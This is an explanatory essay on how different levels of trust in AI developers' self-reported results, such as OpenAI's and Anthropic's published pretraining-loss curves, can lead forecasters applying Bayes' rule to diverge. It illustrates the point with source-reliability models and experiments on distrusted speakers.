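# How differing trust in AI developers' own reports can rationally divide forecasters

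## What do AI developers report about themselves, and why does trust in them affect forecasts?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, are also the main source of public evidence about what those systems can do. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, publish test scores for their models, figures on how much their own staff get done with AI, and predictions about what comes next. A *self-reported result* is any score, capability, productivity figure or forecast that a developer publishes about its own systems. Forecasters use these results to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, but they disagree about how far to believe them, so the same announcement can change two careful readers' estimates by different amounts, and perhaps in different directions.

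### The OpenAI loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a measurement that companies of its kind normally keep to themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token (a word or part of a word), take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

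loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Lower scores are better. OpenAI reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Its leading released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If thescores are in the units Raschka describes, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to about 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

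Two days later METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published an analysis of the timing, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight-line segments to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is uncertain because there are so few points, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

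A reader who takes the numbers at face value will conclude that a part of AI progress that had looked slow for three years has sped up sharply. Raschka welcomed them as support for a familiar argument from the year before, that pretraining had not reached a plateau. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that they should make everyone more confident that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to accelerate.

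A reader who doubts OpenAI learns much less from its figures. The test text came from the company's own codebase, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the test. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of such text. It also changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz thinks is probably wrong but possible. A reader can raise all these objections without thinking that anyone lied, because an honest developer's measurements, or its choice of what to publish, can still be untrustworthy. Even a reader with these doubts learns that OpenAI chose to release the figures and that, according to Pachocki, doing so gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

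METR's involvement does not remove the doubt, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham worked from the numbers OpenAI had published. A reader who distrusts those numbers has the same reason to distrust a trend line fitted to them. A second developer's curve does not remove the doubt entirely either. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that labs rarely share this kind of data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The heights of the two curves are therefore not comparable, but their shapes are. According to the figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026, counting an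 unreleased model, so its curve bends too, though more gently than OpenAI's. That should reassure someone who feared that OpenAI's bend came from a quirk in its test text, but for someone who distrusts AI companies in general, it is another self-reported result.

A forecaster who accepts every reported number must still work out how loss translates into capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. On the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts OpenAI's figures but offers a more mundane explanation for the bend: the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then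 applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep stretch is largely catching up, and a forecaster should be cautious about extending it into 2027.

Outsiders can study the link between loss and ability without OpenAI's help. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among those that reason before answering, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Loss therefore captures much of the progress in capability but also misses much of it. Forecasters can disagree about what OpenAI's figures mean for this reason, but trust in OpenAI bears on the narrower question of whether the figures are what they appear to be.

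### How far an outsider can check a claim

Some self-reported results require almost no trust. The clearest case is a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. Overfeed.news records OpenAI's claim that a model with a loss of about 0.76 produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If such a result comes with a formal proof, a sceptic can run the check independently, although it does not show how much human help the model had.

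Scores on public tests require a little more trust. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it the same questions, but the developer chose the test conditions for the score it published. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, gave an example in July 2024. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad multiple-choice exam when prompted to reason step by step, and compared this with the scores of models that weren't prompted that way. On equal terms, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Both numbers were correct, and a reader who knew what to look for could find the difference in prompting in the caption.

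When a developer reports results from a private test, outsiders lack the questions, the model, or both. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's in-house version of the capability index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4. OpenAI's loss figures are in the same category.

Internal productivity figures are even harder to check, since they describe work done inside the company. Anthropic reported, for example, that its Mythos model had led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code. Giving outsiders access only partly solves this problem. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could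 speed up other developers.

Leaders' forecasts come last because nobody can check them before the predicted date. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. The word "conceivably" makes the claim hard to score even afterwards, because a lack of such advances by the end of 2027 would not show it was false.

The results that bear most directly on timing tend to be the hardest for outsiders to check. Developers have not released their newest models, and the speed of a company's research is visible mainly to the company.

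### Timelines and Bayes' rule

A forecaster's *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI of a stated level of ability will exist. It might put a 10% chance on AI that can do all the work of a leading AI researcher by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2034. News shifts probability towards earlier or later years. For example, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described a strong update towards shorter timelines after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, because AI was already better at AI research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster.

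Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% becomes 1 to 3:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The evidence here is the fact that OpenAI published these figures. The reader is still trying to work out whether the loss really fell as described.

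Suppose four readers each start with a 25% probability that the researcher-level AI will arrive by the end of 2029, and all see the same steep curve. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Response to the report | Chance of such a report if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
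| Believes it less | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Counts it as evidence of the opposite | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 to 6 | 14% |

The reader who ends at 33% is *discounting*, which means moving in the direction the report points, but by less, because of doubts about its source. This reader thinks OpenAI might well have produced an impressive curve even if powerful AI were a long way off, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Chan recommends roughly this attitude to press releases: being suitably sceptical of them without ignoring them. In Chan's experience, their headline claims often mislead, but their specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct.

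The reader who ends at 14% shows *reversal*, which means moving away from the conclusion a report supports because of who made the report. Reversal requires a much stronger belief about the developer. This reader must think that such a curve is more likely to appear when powerful AI is far off than when it is near, perhaps because a company with real advances would keep quiet and one without them would publish charts. Believing that OpenAI is careless, or prone to exaggerate whatever the facts, would not be enough.

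By the same arithmetic, trust in the developer matters less when readers can check a claim. If a sceptic can verify a proof by computer, they don't need to rely on the developer's word, so trusting and doubting readers reach nearly the same likelihood ratio for the theorem. With a private score or a productivity figure, they have little to go on except their opinion of the company.

### Moving apart

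*Polarization* means that two people's beliefs move further apart after they receive the same evidence. Discounting is enough to produce it. The reader who trusts OpenAI and the reader who believes it less both start at 25% and finish 24 percentage points apart, although both now think early AI is more likely than they did before. The gap is 43 points between the trusting reader, who finishes at 57%, and the reader who reverses, who finishes at 14%. These two move in opposite directions because they disagree about whether the announcement was evidence for early AI, while the first pair agree that it was.

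The effect of differing trust also depends on where people start. If a trusting reader starts at 50% and a discounting reader at 10%, the same ratios of 4 and 1.5 move them to 80% and 14%, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 66. If the trusting reader instead starts at 10% and the discounting reader at 50%, they finish at 31% and 60%, and the gap shrinks to 29 points. Differing trust therefore pushes people apart most when those who already expect AI soon are also the ones who believe the developers.

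As the table shows, two people who reason correctly and disagree only about a developer's reliability can move apart after reading its announcement, if moving apart includes moving the same way by different amounts. They must share the same starting odds and the same view of what the figures would imply if they were sound. A dispute between gw and someone who expects the steep fall in loss to continue would not qualify, since both may accept OpenAI's numbers. It is harder to establish whether the two people can move in opposite directions, because that depends on whether a reader can assign a likelihood ratio below 1 to a developer's favourable report without making a mistake.

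Forecasters are "rational" here if they start with certain probabilities, including probabilities about how reliable the developer is, and update them by Bayes' rule. Their initial trust need not be justified. Someone who distrusts OpenAI because of a grudge against a former employer in the same industry can still update correctly, as can someone who believes everything the company publishes because a friend works there.

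## When does distrust weaken a claim, and when does it turn the claim against itself?

To treat a developer's claim as evidence that it is false, a reader needs to believe more than that the developer exaggerates. How much more depends on how likely they think the developer is to be untrustworthy, and on what they think an untrustworthy developer would do. Philosophers worked out the arithmetic for witnesses and experts, and it applies to AI companies with little change.

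### A developer that is either right or random

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe a source that gives a yes-or-no report. With probability ρ the source is reliable, so it says yes if the claim is true and no if it is false. Otherwise it is a *randomizing source*, which says yes with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model can carry out a research project without help. A reliable developer would announce this only if it were true, but one that reports at random might announce it either way.

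chance of the announcement if the claim is true = ρ + a(1 − ρ)

chance of the announcement if the claim is false = a(1 − ρ)

likelihood ratio = 1 + ρ / (a(1 − ρ))

The fraction is positive for anyone who sees any chance that the developer is reliable, so for them the ratio is above 1. Henderson and Gebharter derive this result in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, although they invert the ratio, so theirs is below 1. As trust falls, the ratio shrinks towards 1, reaching it only when ρ is zero. Distrust of this kind can lead a reader to discount an announcement, or to ignore it if ρ is zero, but never to treat it as evidence against the claim.

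Many people who distrust AI companies think that they exaggerate, which in this model means that a is high. A reader might start at 50% and give the developer only a 10% chance of being reliable. If a is 0.5, the announcement moves this reader to 55%. If a is 1, so that an unreliable developer always makes the announcement, the reader still moves up, to just under 53%. But believing that the developer exaggerates gives this reader a reason to take its bad news seriously. If a is 0.9, an admission that the model cannot do the work would move the reader from 50% down to 32%, because an unreliable developer would seldom admit it.

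The model also assumes that the source's reliability does not depend on whether the claim is true. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend this for ordinary cases, since whether vaccines cause autism has no influence on the character of the person who says so. The assumption is less obvious for a company, which may be more tempted to bluff when it has nothing to show. But dropping it does not make reversal possible, because a mixture of reliable and randomizing developers makes the announcement with probability at least a if the claim is true and at most a if it is false, even if the mixture differs between the two cases.

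Henderson and Gebharter conclude that a single report cannot polarize people about the claim itself. By "polarize" they mean move people in opposite directions, so discounting can still widen the gap between two readers' beliefs. They also find that one report can polarize people's trust in the source. Trust rises if the reader already gave the claim a probability above a, and falls if they gave it less. Suppose a is 0.5 and two readers both put a 60% chance on the developer being reliable, but one thinks the claim 75% likely and the other 25%. The announcement makes both more confident in the claim, but the first reader's trust rises to 69% while the second's falls to 43%. They will then weigh the developer's announcements on other matters differently.

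### A developer that misleads

Distrust turns a claim against itself only when the source is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a systematic liar who says that your destination is to the left, in which case you should turn right.

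Merdes and colleagues point out that Bovens and Hartmann's model could easily include liars as well as reliable and randomizing sources. Suppose the reader assigns probability q to the developer being anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to make the claim if the claim is false (probability b₁) than if it is true (probability b₀). The remaining probability, r = 1 − ρ − q, is that the developer is a randomizer.

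chance of the announcement if the claim is true = ρ + ra + qb₀

chance of the announcement if the claim is false = ra + qb₁

The likelihood ratio is below 1 when the second line is larger than the first. The term ra appears in both and cancels, so reversal occurs exactly when

q(b₁ − b₀) > ρ

Since b₁ − b₀ cannot exceed 1, a claim counts against itself only if the reader thinks the developer is more likely to be anti-reliable than reliable, and usually much more likely. How often a randomizing developer boasts affects only the size of the change, not its direction.

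Three hypothetical readers each start with a 50% probability that the developer's model can do the research project, and each sets a at 0.5. Reader A mostly trusts the developer. Readers B and C both give the developer only a 10% chance of being reliable, but B thinks it otherwise reports at random, while C thinks there is an even chance that it is anti-reliable, with b₀ at 0.3 and b₁ at 0.9.

| Reader | Reliable | Randomizing | Anti-reliable | Chance of announcement if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after announcement | Belief after silence |
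|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 55% | 45% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 41% | 61% |

B and C think the developer is equally likely to be reliable, but they revise their forecasts in opposite directions because they disagree about what an unreliable developer does. A survey that measured only how much forecasters trust OpenAI could not distinguish B from C.

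With ρ at 10% and the same values of b₀ and b₁, C would reverse only if C's probability of anti-reliability were above 17%. The threshold is lower if reliable developers are secretive. If they never make false announcements but keep half of their real advances to themselves, an announcement is weaker evidence of a real advance, and C would reverse at anything above about 8%. Secrecy alone would not make C reverse, because an announcement still favours the claim when q is zero.

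A forecaster usually wants to predict something further off than the success of the one model announced, such as whether AI will be able to do all the work of a leading researcher by the end of 2029. Bovens and Hartmann allow for this by placing a testable consequence, here the model's success, between the hypothesis and the report. Suppose that success has a probability of 0.8 if researcher-level AI is coming by that date and 0.3 if it is not. Starting from 50% on the forecast, A now moves to 64%, B to 52% and C to 45%. Each moves in the same direction as before but by less, because even a completely reliable announcement would not settle when such AI will arrive.

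### What silence has to do

Reader C's position carries an obligation that is easy to overlook. If an announcement makes the claim less likely, the absence of an announcement must make it more likely. C expects the announcement with probability 0.55, halfway between 0.45 and 0.65. It would take C down to 41%, so silence has to take C up to 61%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must average out at the starting point:

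0.55 × 41% + 0.45 × 61% = 50%

This gives a practical test of whether someone who reverses is updating consistently. In the previous section's example, a reader fell from 25% to 14% after seeing OpenAI's steep loss curve. By the same arithmetic, that reader would have had to rise to 37% if no such curve had appeared. AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, so a consistent reader of this kind should have come to expect powerful AI sooner during the months when OpenAI published nothing. If C expects any announcement to come within ten weeks and none does, C's rise from 50% to 61% should be spread over those weeks, at about a point a week. Someone who lowers their forecast after every product launch and never raises it in a quiet month is not following Bayes' rule, whatever they believe about the company.

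Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, uses the same principle, which philosophers call Reflection and mathematicians call the martingale property, to object to explanations of this kind. On standard Bayesian models, your probability for a claim must equal the probability you now expect to have after learning more. If you expect better information to make you more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. Dorst accepts that two Bayesians who disagree about a source's reliability can move apart after a report, and cites Henderson and Gebharter's model as an example. But neither can count on moving in a particular direction beforehand, because they don't know which report they will receive, and the opposite report would move them the other way.

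The objection means that a forecaster cannot rationally hold the familiar view that whatever Anthropic publishes next will leave them more sceptical that AI is close. If they expect that, they should be more sceptical already.

Reflection constrains the average of the possible changes, though, and not the most likely one. Suppose a reader at 50% is 90% sure that an announcement is coming and would drop to 48% if it came. This is consistent as long as they would rise to 68% if it didn't. They can predict, with 90% confidence, that their next change of mind will be a small step down, but they cannot consistently expect a string of small steps down with no chance of a larger step up.

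The objection also doesn't prevent A and B from knowing in advance that their forecasts will move apart. A will be 25 points above B after an announcement and 25 points below B after silence, so the gap is predictable, but they can't know beforehand which of them will expect more from the developer's model.

Dorst is criticising the standard model, because people can often predict how their opinions will change. Dorst could tell, for example, that reading Steven Pinker's book would bring more optimism about the economic system and reading Thomas Piketty's would bring less. Dorst argues that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a careful person should be unsure how to respond to it. Suppose you see a word with missing letters and have to judge whether any word fits. If you find one, you know the answer, but if you don't, you may have missed it, so you should stay close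 to 50%. Over many such puzzles, you can expect your average confidence that a word fits to rise. A reader who finds flaws more easily in bullish company reports than in bearish ones might drift predictably towards scepticism in the same way. That would be a different explanation from differing trust, and it means giving up the assumption that reasoners always know what their evidence supports, which isn't necessary to explain Reader C's reversal.

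### Can a reader learn that a source is anti-reliable?

C began with a 50% suspicion that the developer was anti-reliable. A different model, which the philosopher Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere, addresses whether a reader could arrive at that suspicion from the developer's reports alone. It places sources on a scale from always wrong, through random, to always right. The reader holds a probability distribution over positions on the scale, and a report multiplies the odds on the claim by M/(1 − M), where M is the average of that distribution. If M is below 0.5, the report makes the claim less likely. Olsson's model is more flexible than Bovens and Hartmann's in allowing degrees of unreliability, but it treats a source as equally accurate about true and false claims. It therefore has no direct way to represent a developer like the one C imagines, which makes many announcements whether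 or not they are true.

The reader also revises the distribution after every report, trusting the source more if the claim fits what the reader already believes and less if it does not. Merdes and colleagues contrast this *belief-based* trust with *outcome-based* trust, which depends on whether the source's past claims turned out to be true.

Belief-based trust can appear to make a reader who starts out trusting a developer treat its claims as evidence for the opposite. Suppose a reader thinks fast AI progress is only 10% likely but gives the developer an average reliability of 0.67, using the starting distribution from Merdes and colleagues' simulations. The developer then makes four separate claims that all point to fast progress.

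| Claims heard | Average reliability, updating step by step | Belief, updating step by step | Belief, weighing all the claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 21% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 19% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 14% | 36% |

The last column gives the correct answer for a reader who keeps track of everything, and in it every claim raises belief. A reader who updates step by step is persuaded by the first two claims but put off by the next two, because by then the developer has said so many implausible things that the reader treats its word as evidence against what it claims.

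The step-by-step method goes wrong because, after the first claim, the reader's opinions about the claim and about the developer are no longer independent. The developer is probably unreliable if progress is slow, and probably reliable if it is fast. The step-by-step reader ignores this condition, lowers trust across the board, and then treats the lower trust as a new reason to doubt the next claim. Merdes and colleagues argue that, in general, applying Olsson's model this way gives evidence the wrong weight and makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive. They also doubt that real people could do much better, since nobody can plan in advance for every report a source might make.

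Their simulations suggest that it is hard to detect a source that is usually wrong. They gave simulated reasoners ten reports from one source and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. The reasoners began with 50% confidence in the claim and an average trust in the source of about 0.66. When the source was wrong more often than right, reasoners using Olsson's model or a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's failed to discover this. Someone who has only a source's reports cannot tell whether it is consistently wrong or consistently right. Telling the reasoners how often claims of this sort are true helped those using Olsson's model, though large errors remained. So reader C needs grounds from outside the developer's announcements, such as a record of failed claims or an argument about the company's incentives.

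The problem can get worse in groups. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated networks of 50 reasoners who started with the same belief and the same trust, then passed messages to their neighbours. Talking usually helped them find the truth. But in some runs, those who updated their trust split into lasting camps because each side came to treat the other's messages as evidence for its own view. These reasoners also used the step-by-step method, and von Sydow and colleagues call them naive Bayesians. The simulation plausibly describes how people behave on social media, but it does not prove that ideal reasoners would divide this way.

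### Do people reverse on speakers they distrust?

Early experiments on distrusted speakers studied discounting, where distrust weakens a claim. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, asked 120 students how far they believed that an energy drink would give them more energy, then showed them a message about it and asked again. Some students saw the message as a report from an independent consumer watchdog, and others as a circular email from an address resembling spam. The watchdog's version changed beliefs significantly more when the message relied on athletes' endorsements, but the two sources did not differ significantly when it gave ingredients and test results. Detailed content seems to have made up for much of the distrust, even though the students could not check the figures.

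Hahn and colleagues also describe a case where a favourable statement lowers belief without any suspicion of lying. If a reference letter for a university applicant says only that James is punctual and polite, the reader concludes that the writer had nothing better to report. The effect depends on the writer being in a position to know James's abilities. Similarly, if an AI company launched a new model and praised only its friendlier tone, people who trust the company might lower their forecasts. Anyone studying reversal has to separate this effect from distrust, because both can make good news lower an estimate.

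Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested anti-reliability directly. On a scale from 0 to 10, 99 participants rated how convincing they found a claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then rated it again after imagining that a particular person had said it. Ratings rose by 1.84 points on average when the speaker was well placed to know, such as a clinical nurse specialist, and fell by 0.72 when the speaker was a drug addict or an oven salesperson working on commission. Among 79 new participants, the fall was 1.73. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model over Bovens and Hartmann's, in which an unreliable speaker can never lower belief.

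The falls could also reflect discounting rather than reversal. Participants first rated a claim that appeared on the page without a speaker, and people tend to give some credit to a plain statement of fact. Someone might put the claim at 50% if nobody had made it, go to 65% on reading it in a questionnaire, and drop to 55% on hearing that it comes from a salesperson. The rating has fallen by 10 points, but the salesperson's word still counts slightly in the claim's favour. To show reversal, the experiment would need a rating from before anyone had asserted the claim.

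*Processing Political Misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison, made during the 2016 US presidential primaries with true and false statements by Donald Trump. According to MIT News, Republicans who supported Trump were more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism when the researchers attributed it to him than when they gave no source. This is good evidence that naming a trusted source makes a claim more believable, but it does not settle how naming a distrusted source affects belief.

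*Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) came closer to the right starting point. In summer 2015, Madsen recruited 252 American voters online, 57.5% of them Democrats and 13.5% Republicans. They read short dialogues in which one speaker had no idea whether an unnamed policy was good, and the other mentioned that a presidential candidate had publicly supported or attacked it. Participants then estimated the probability that the policy was good. Madsen assumed that they started at 50% but did not measure this.

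Participants put the probability that the policy was good at 65.32% on average after hearing that Bernie Sanders supported it, and at 36.84% after hearing that he attacked it. For Trump, whom they rated lowest for both trustworthiness and expertise, the pattern reversed, with averages of 31.39% after support and 63.51% after an attack. As a group they passed a version of the silence test, since Trump's opposition raised their estimate and his support lowered it.

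Madsen also asked how likely different kinds of people would be to support good and bad policies, in effect asking for b₀ and b₁. For someone with neither trustworthiness nor expertise, participants on average put the chance of support at 18% for a good policy and 71% for a bad one. Applying Bayes' rule to the average answers and the average ratings of Trump gives a prediction of 31.3% after an endorsement, almost exactly what participants gave. Across all five candidates, Madsen's model accounted for 82% of the variation in average responses, but for individual responses it accounted for only 46% after support and 32% after an attack.

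Of these experiments, Madsen's gives the best evidence that ordinary people reverse, and that they do so roughly as their other stated beliefs require. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a company's test scores, because whether a policy is "good" depends partly on what a voter wants, while a benchmark score doesn't depend on the reader's values. A Democrat who hears that Trump supports a policy learns something about its likely content, and can reasonably like it less without thinking that Trump misstated any fact.

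Participants also expected an untrustworthy person without expertise to favour bad policies more strongly than an untrustworthy expert would. The gap between bad and good policies was 53 percentage points for the non-expert and 25 for the expert. This is odd if the worry was deception, because misleading people consistently requires knowing the truth, so the expert should have had the larger gap. A developer that did not know how good its own models were would be a randomizing source, however dishonest it was, so forecasters could only discount its announcements, not treat them as evidence for the opposite.

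## Did distrust of climate scientists really make people update in reverse?

The idea that distrust can rationally make people update in reverse owes much to an experiment on climate change. In 2013, John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and strong supporters of free markets seemed to become less convinced that humans are the cause. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) argued in *Rational Irrationality* that someone who follows Bayes' rule could respond this way if they distrusted the scientists enough. The evidence that anyone did so is weak. The effect was small, it did not appear in a later, larger American sample, and the explanation depends on a number that probably can't be estimated precisely from the data.

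### How a third variable can divide two people

Cook and Lewandowsky took their method from *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014), which uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. In the simplest network, a single arrow runs from a hypothesis to the evidence. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, their beliefs must then move in the same direction, however far apart they start.

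Two people's beliefs can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if a third variable affects that evidence other than through the hypothesis. In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

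A developer's announcement fits this pattern because it depends both on whether the claim is true and on what kind of developer is making it. The pattern allows opposite movement but doesn't guarantee it, because reversal also requires an anti-reliable source. To test whether opposite movement depends on unusual probabilities, Jern and colleagues filled three such networks with random ones and ran 20,000 trials for each set-up. In 5% to 12% of trials, pairs of simulated people with different starting beliefs moved further apart in opposite directions. This suggests that the effect doesn't require a very rare combination of probabilities, though random networks are a poor guide to how often it happens in real life.

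Jern and colleagues also used their networks to reinterpret older experiments, including one from 1975 in which the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people a story about church leaders covering up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less certain of their faith and more religious readers became more certain. Batson thought the believers were reacting defensively. Jern and colleagues suggested that believers might expect true Christianity to come under attack, so that an attack would count in its favour. With the probabilities in their example, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%. They claimed only that Batson's results could not rule out this kind of reasoning.

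In a task where the experimenter supplied all the probabilities, people's beliefs moved apart less than Bayes' rule required. Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a medical puzzle in which two test results pointed to different diseases. Depending on how common each disease was, the conflicting results should have made a careful reasoner more certain of the original diagnosis, less certain, or neither. Among participants who also had to choose which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% in the control group. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the puzzle with 314 people and found a similar difference, 45% against 31%. On average, though, certainty rose barely more than in the control group, while an ideal reasoner would have gone from 65%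 to 83%.

### The climate experiment

Cook and Lewandowsky's network has four nodes: a person's worldview, their trust in climate scientists, the hypothesis that humans are causing global warming, and the scientific consensus that they are. Worldview affects both trust in the scientists and belief in the hypothesis, which together affect whether the person expects scientists to agree. Cook and Lewandowsky measured worldview by support for free markets, because people who favour unregulated markets are more likely to reject climate science.

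The survey covered 325 Americans in February 2013 and 400 Australians in April. Some participants read a short text with a graphic about the 97% agreement among climate scientists, and a control group did not. Some in each group also saw a quotation from a prominent climate scientist, which made little difference to the pattern. Everyone answered the questions only once, so the study compares people who saw the message with similar people who didn't, and did not observe anyone changing their mind.

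Participants who saw the message thought on average that 91% of climate scientists agreed, compared with 57% in the control group. Acceptance of human-caused warming also rose slightly overall. In Australia it rose most among free-market supporters, which narrowed the political gap. In the United States the gap widened, and the strongest free-market supporters were less accepting of human-caused warming if they had seen the message.

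These differences in acceptance were small. Cook and Lewandowsky report partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For the message, it was 0.298 on perceived consensus but only 0.011 on acceptance of warming, compared with 0.262 for worldview on acceptance. For the difference between the two countries' patterns, it was 0.005 on acceptance, with a p-value of .060, just above the usual .05 threshold. The p-value was .042 on a related question about how much humans had contributed to trends such as rising sea levels. Cook and Lewandowsky say that separate analyses of each country confirm the patterns, and they reasonably point out that a short text could hardly have had a large effect. But two results on either side of the threshold are weak evidence for a claim about a small minority of one country's sample.

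The published graphs show straight lines fitted to everyone's answers. If the message makes the American line steeper, it can cross the line for Americans who didn't see the message. If they cross, the model will show a fall among the strongest free-market supporters even if very few of them took part. Comparing those supporters directly, with and without the message, would be more convincing.

The American groups may also have differed in ways that random assignment should have prevented. Participants who saw a message had to pass a check that they had read it. Cook and Lewandowsky fitted their model to 1,177 data points in the United States and 1,400 in Australia. Their description of the fitting suggests that each control participant supplied four data points and each participant who saw the message supplied three. If so, the Australian groups had 200 people each, but the American study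 had 202 people in the control group and only 123 in the message group. Perhaps many Americans failed the reading check. If those who failed differed politically from those who passed, excluding them could explain some of the backfire.

It is also unclear what the free-market supporters took from the message. According to the paper's abstract, perceived consensus fell among strong American supporters of free markets, but according to its results section, it rose about equally across the political range. The second version fits the story about distrust much better, since it describes people who accept that the scientists agree and hold it against them. People who concluded that fewer scientists agreed would instead have misread or rejected the message.

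### What the fitted model implies

Cook and Lewandowsky estimated the network's probabilities from their data, whereas earlier work had chosen them to illustrate a point. The most important probabilities are how likely a person thinks a scientific consensus would be if humans are causing warming, and how likely if they are not.

| Person | Chance of a consensus if warming is human-caused | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
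|---|---|---|---|
| American who distrusts climate scientists | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| American who trusts them | 0.77 | 0.01 | 68 |
| Australian who distrusts them | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Australian who trusts them | 0.98 | 0.00 | extremely large |

By these estimates, an American who completely distrusts climate scientists should treat their agreement as strong evidence against human-caused warming. A distrustful Australian should discount the agreement but still count it as weak evidence in favour. The Australian result depends on the order of the columns in the published estimates, because swapping trust and the hypothesis would make distrustful Australians update in reverse too. The paper's graphs show Australians' trust barely changing, which confirms the order used here. With that order, the model moves trust from 64% to 65% for someone in the middle of the free-market scale, while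 the other order would move it to 84%.

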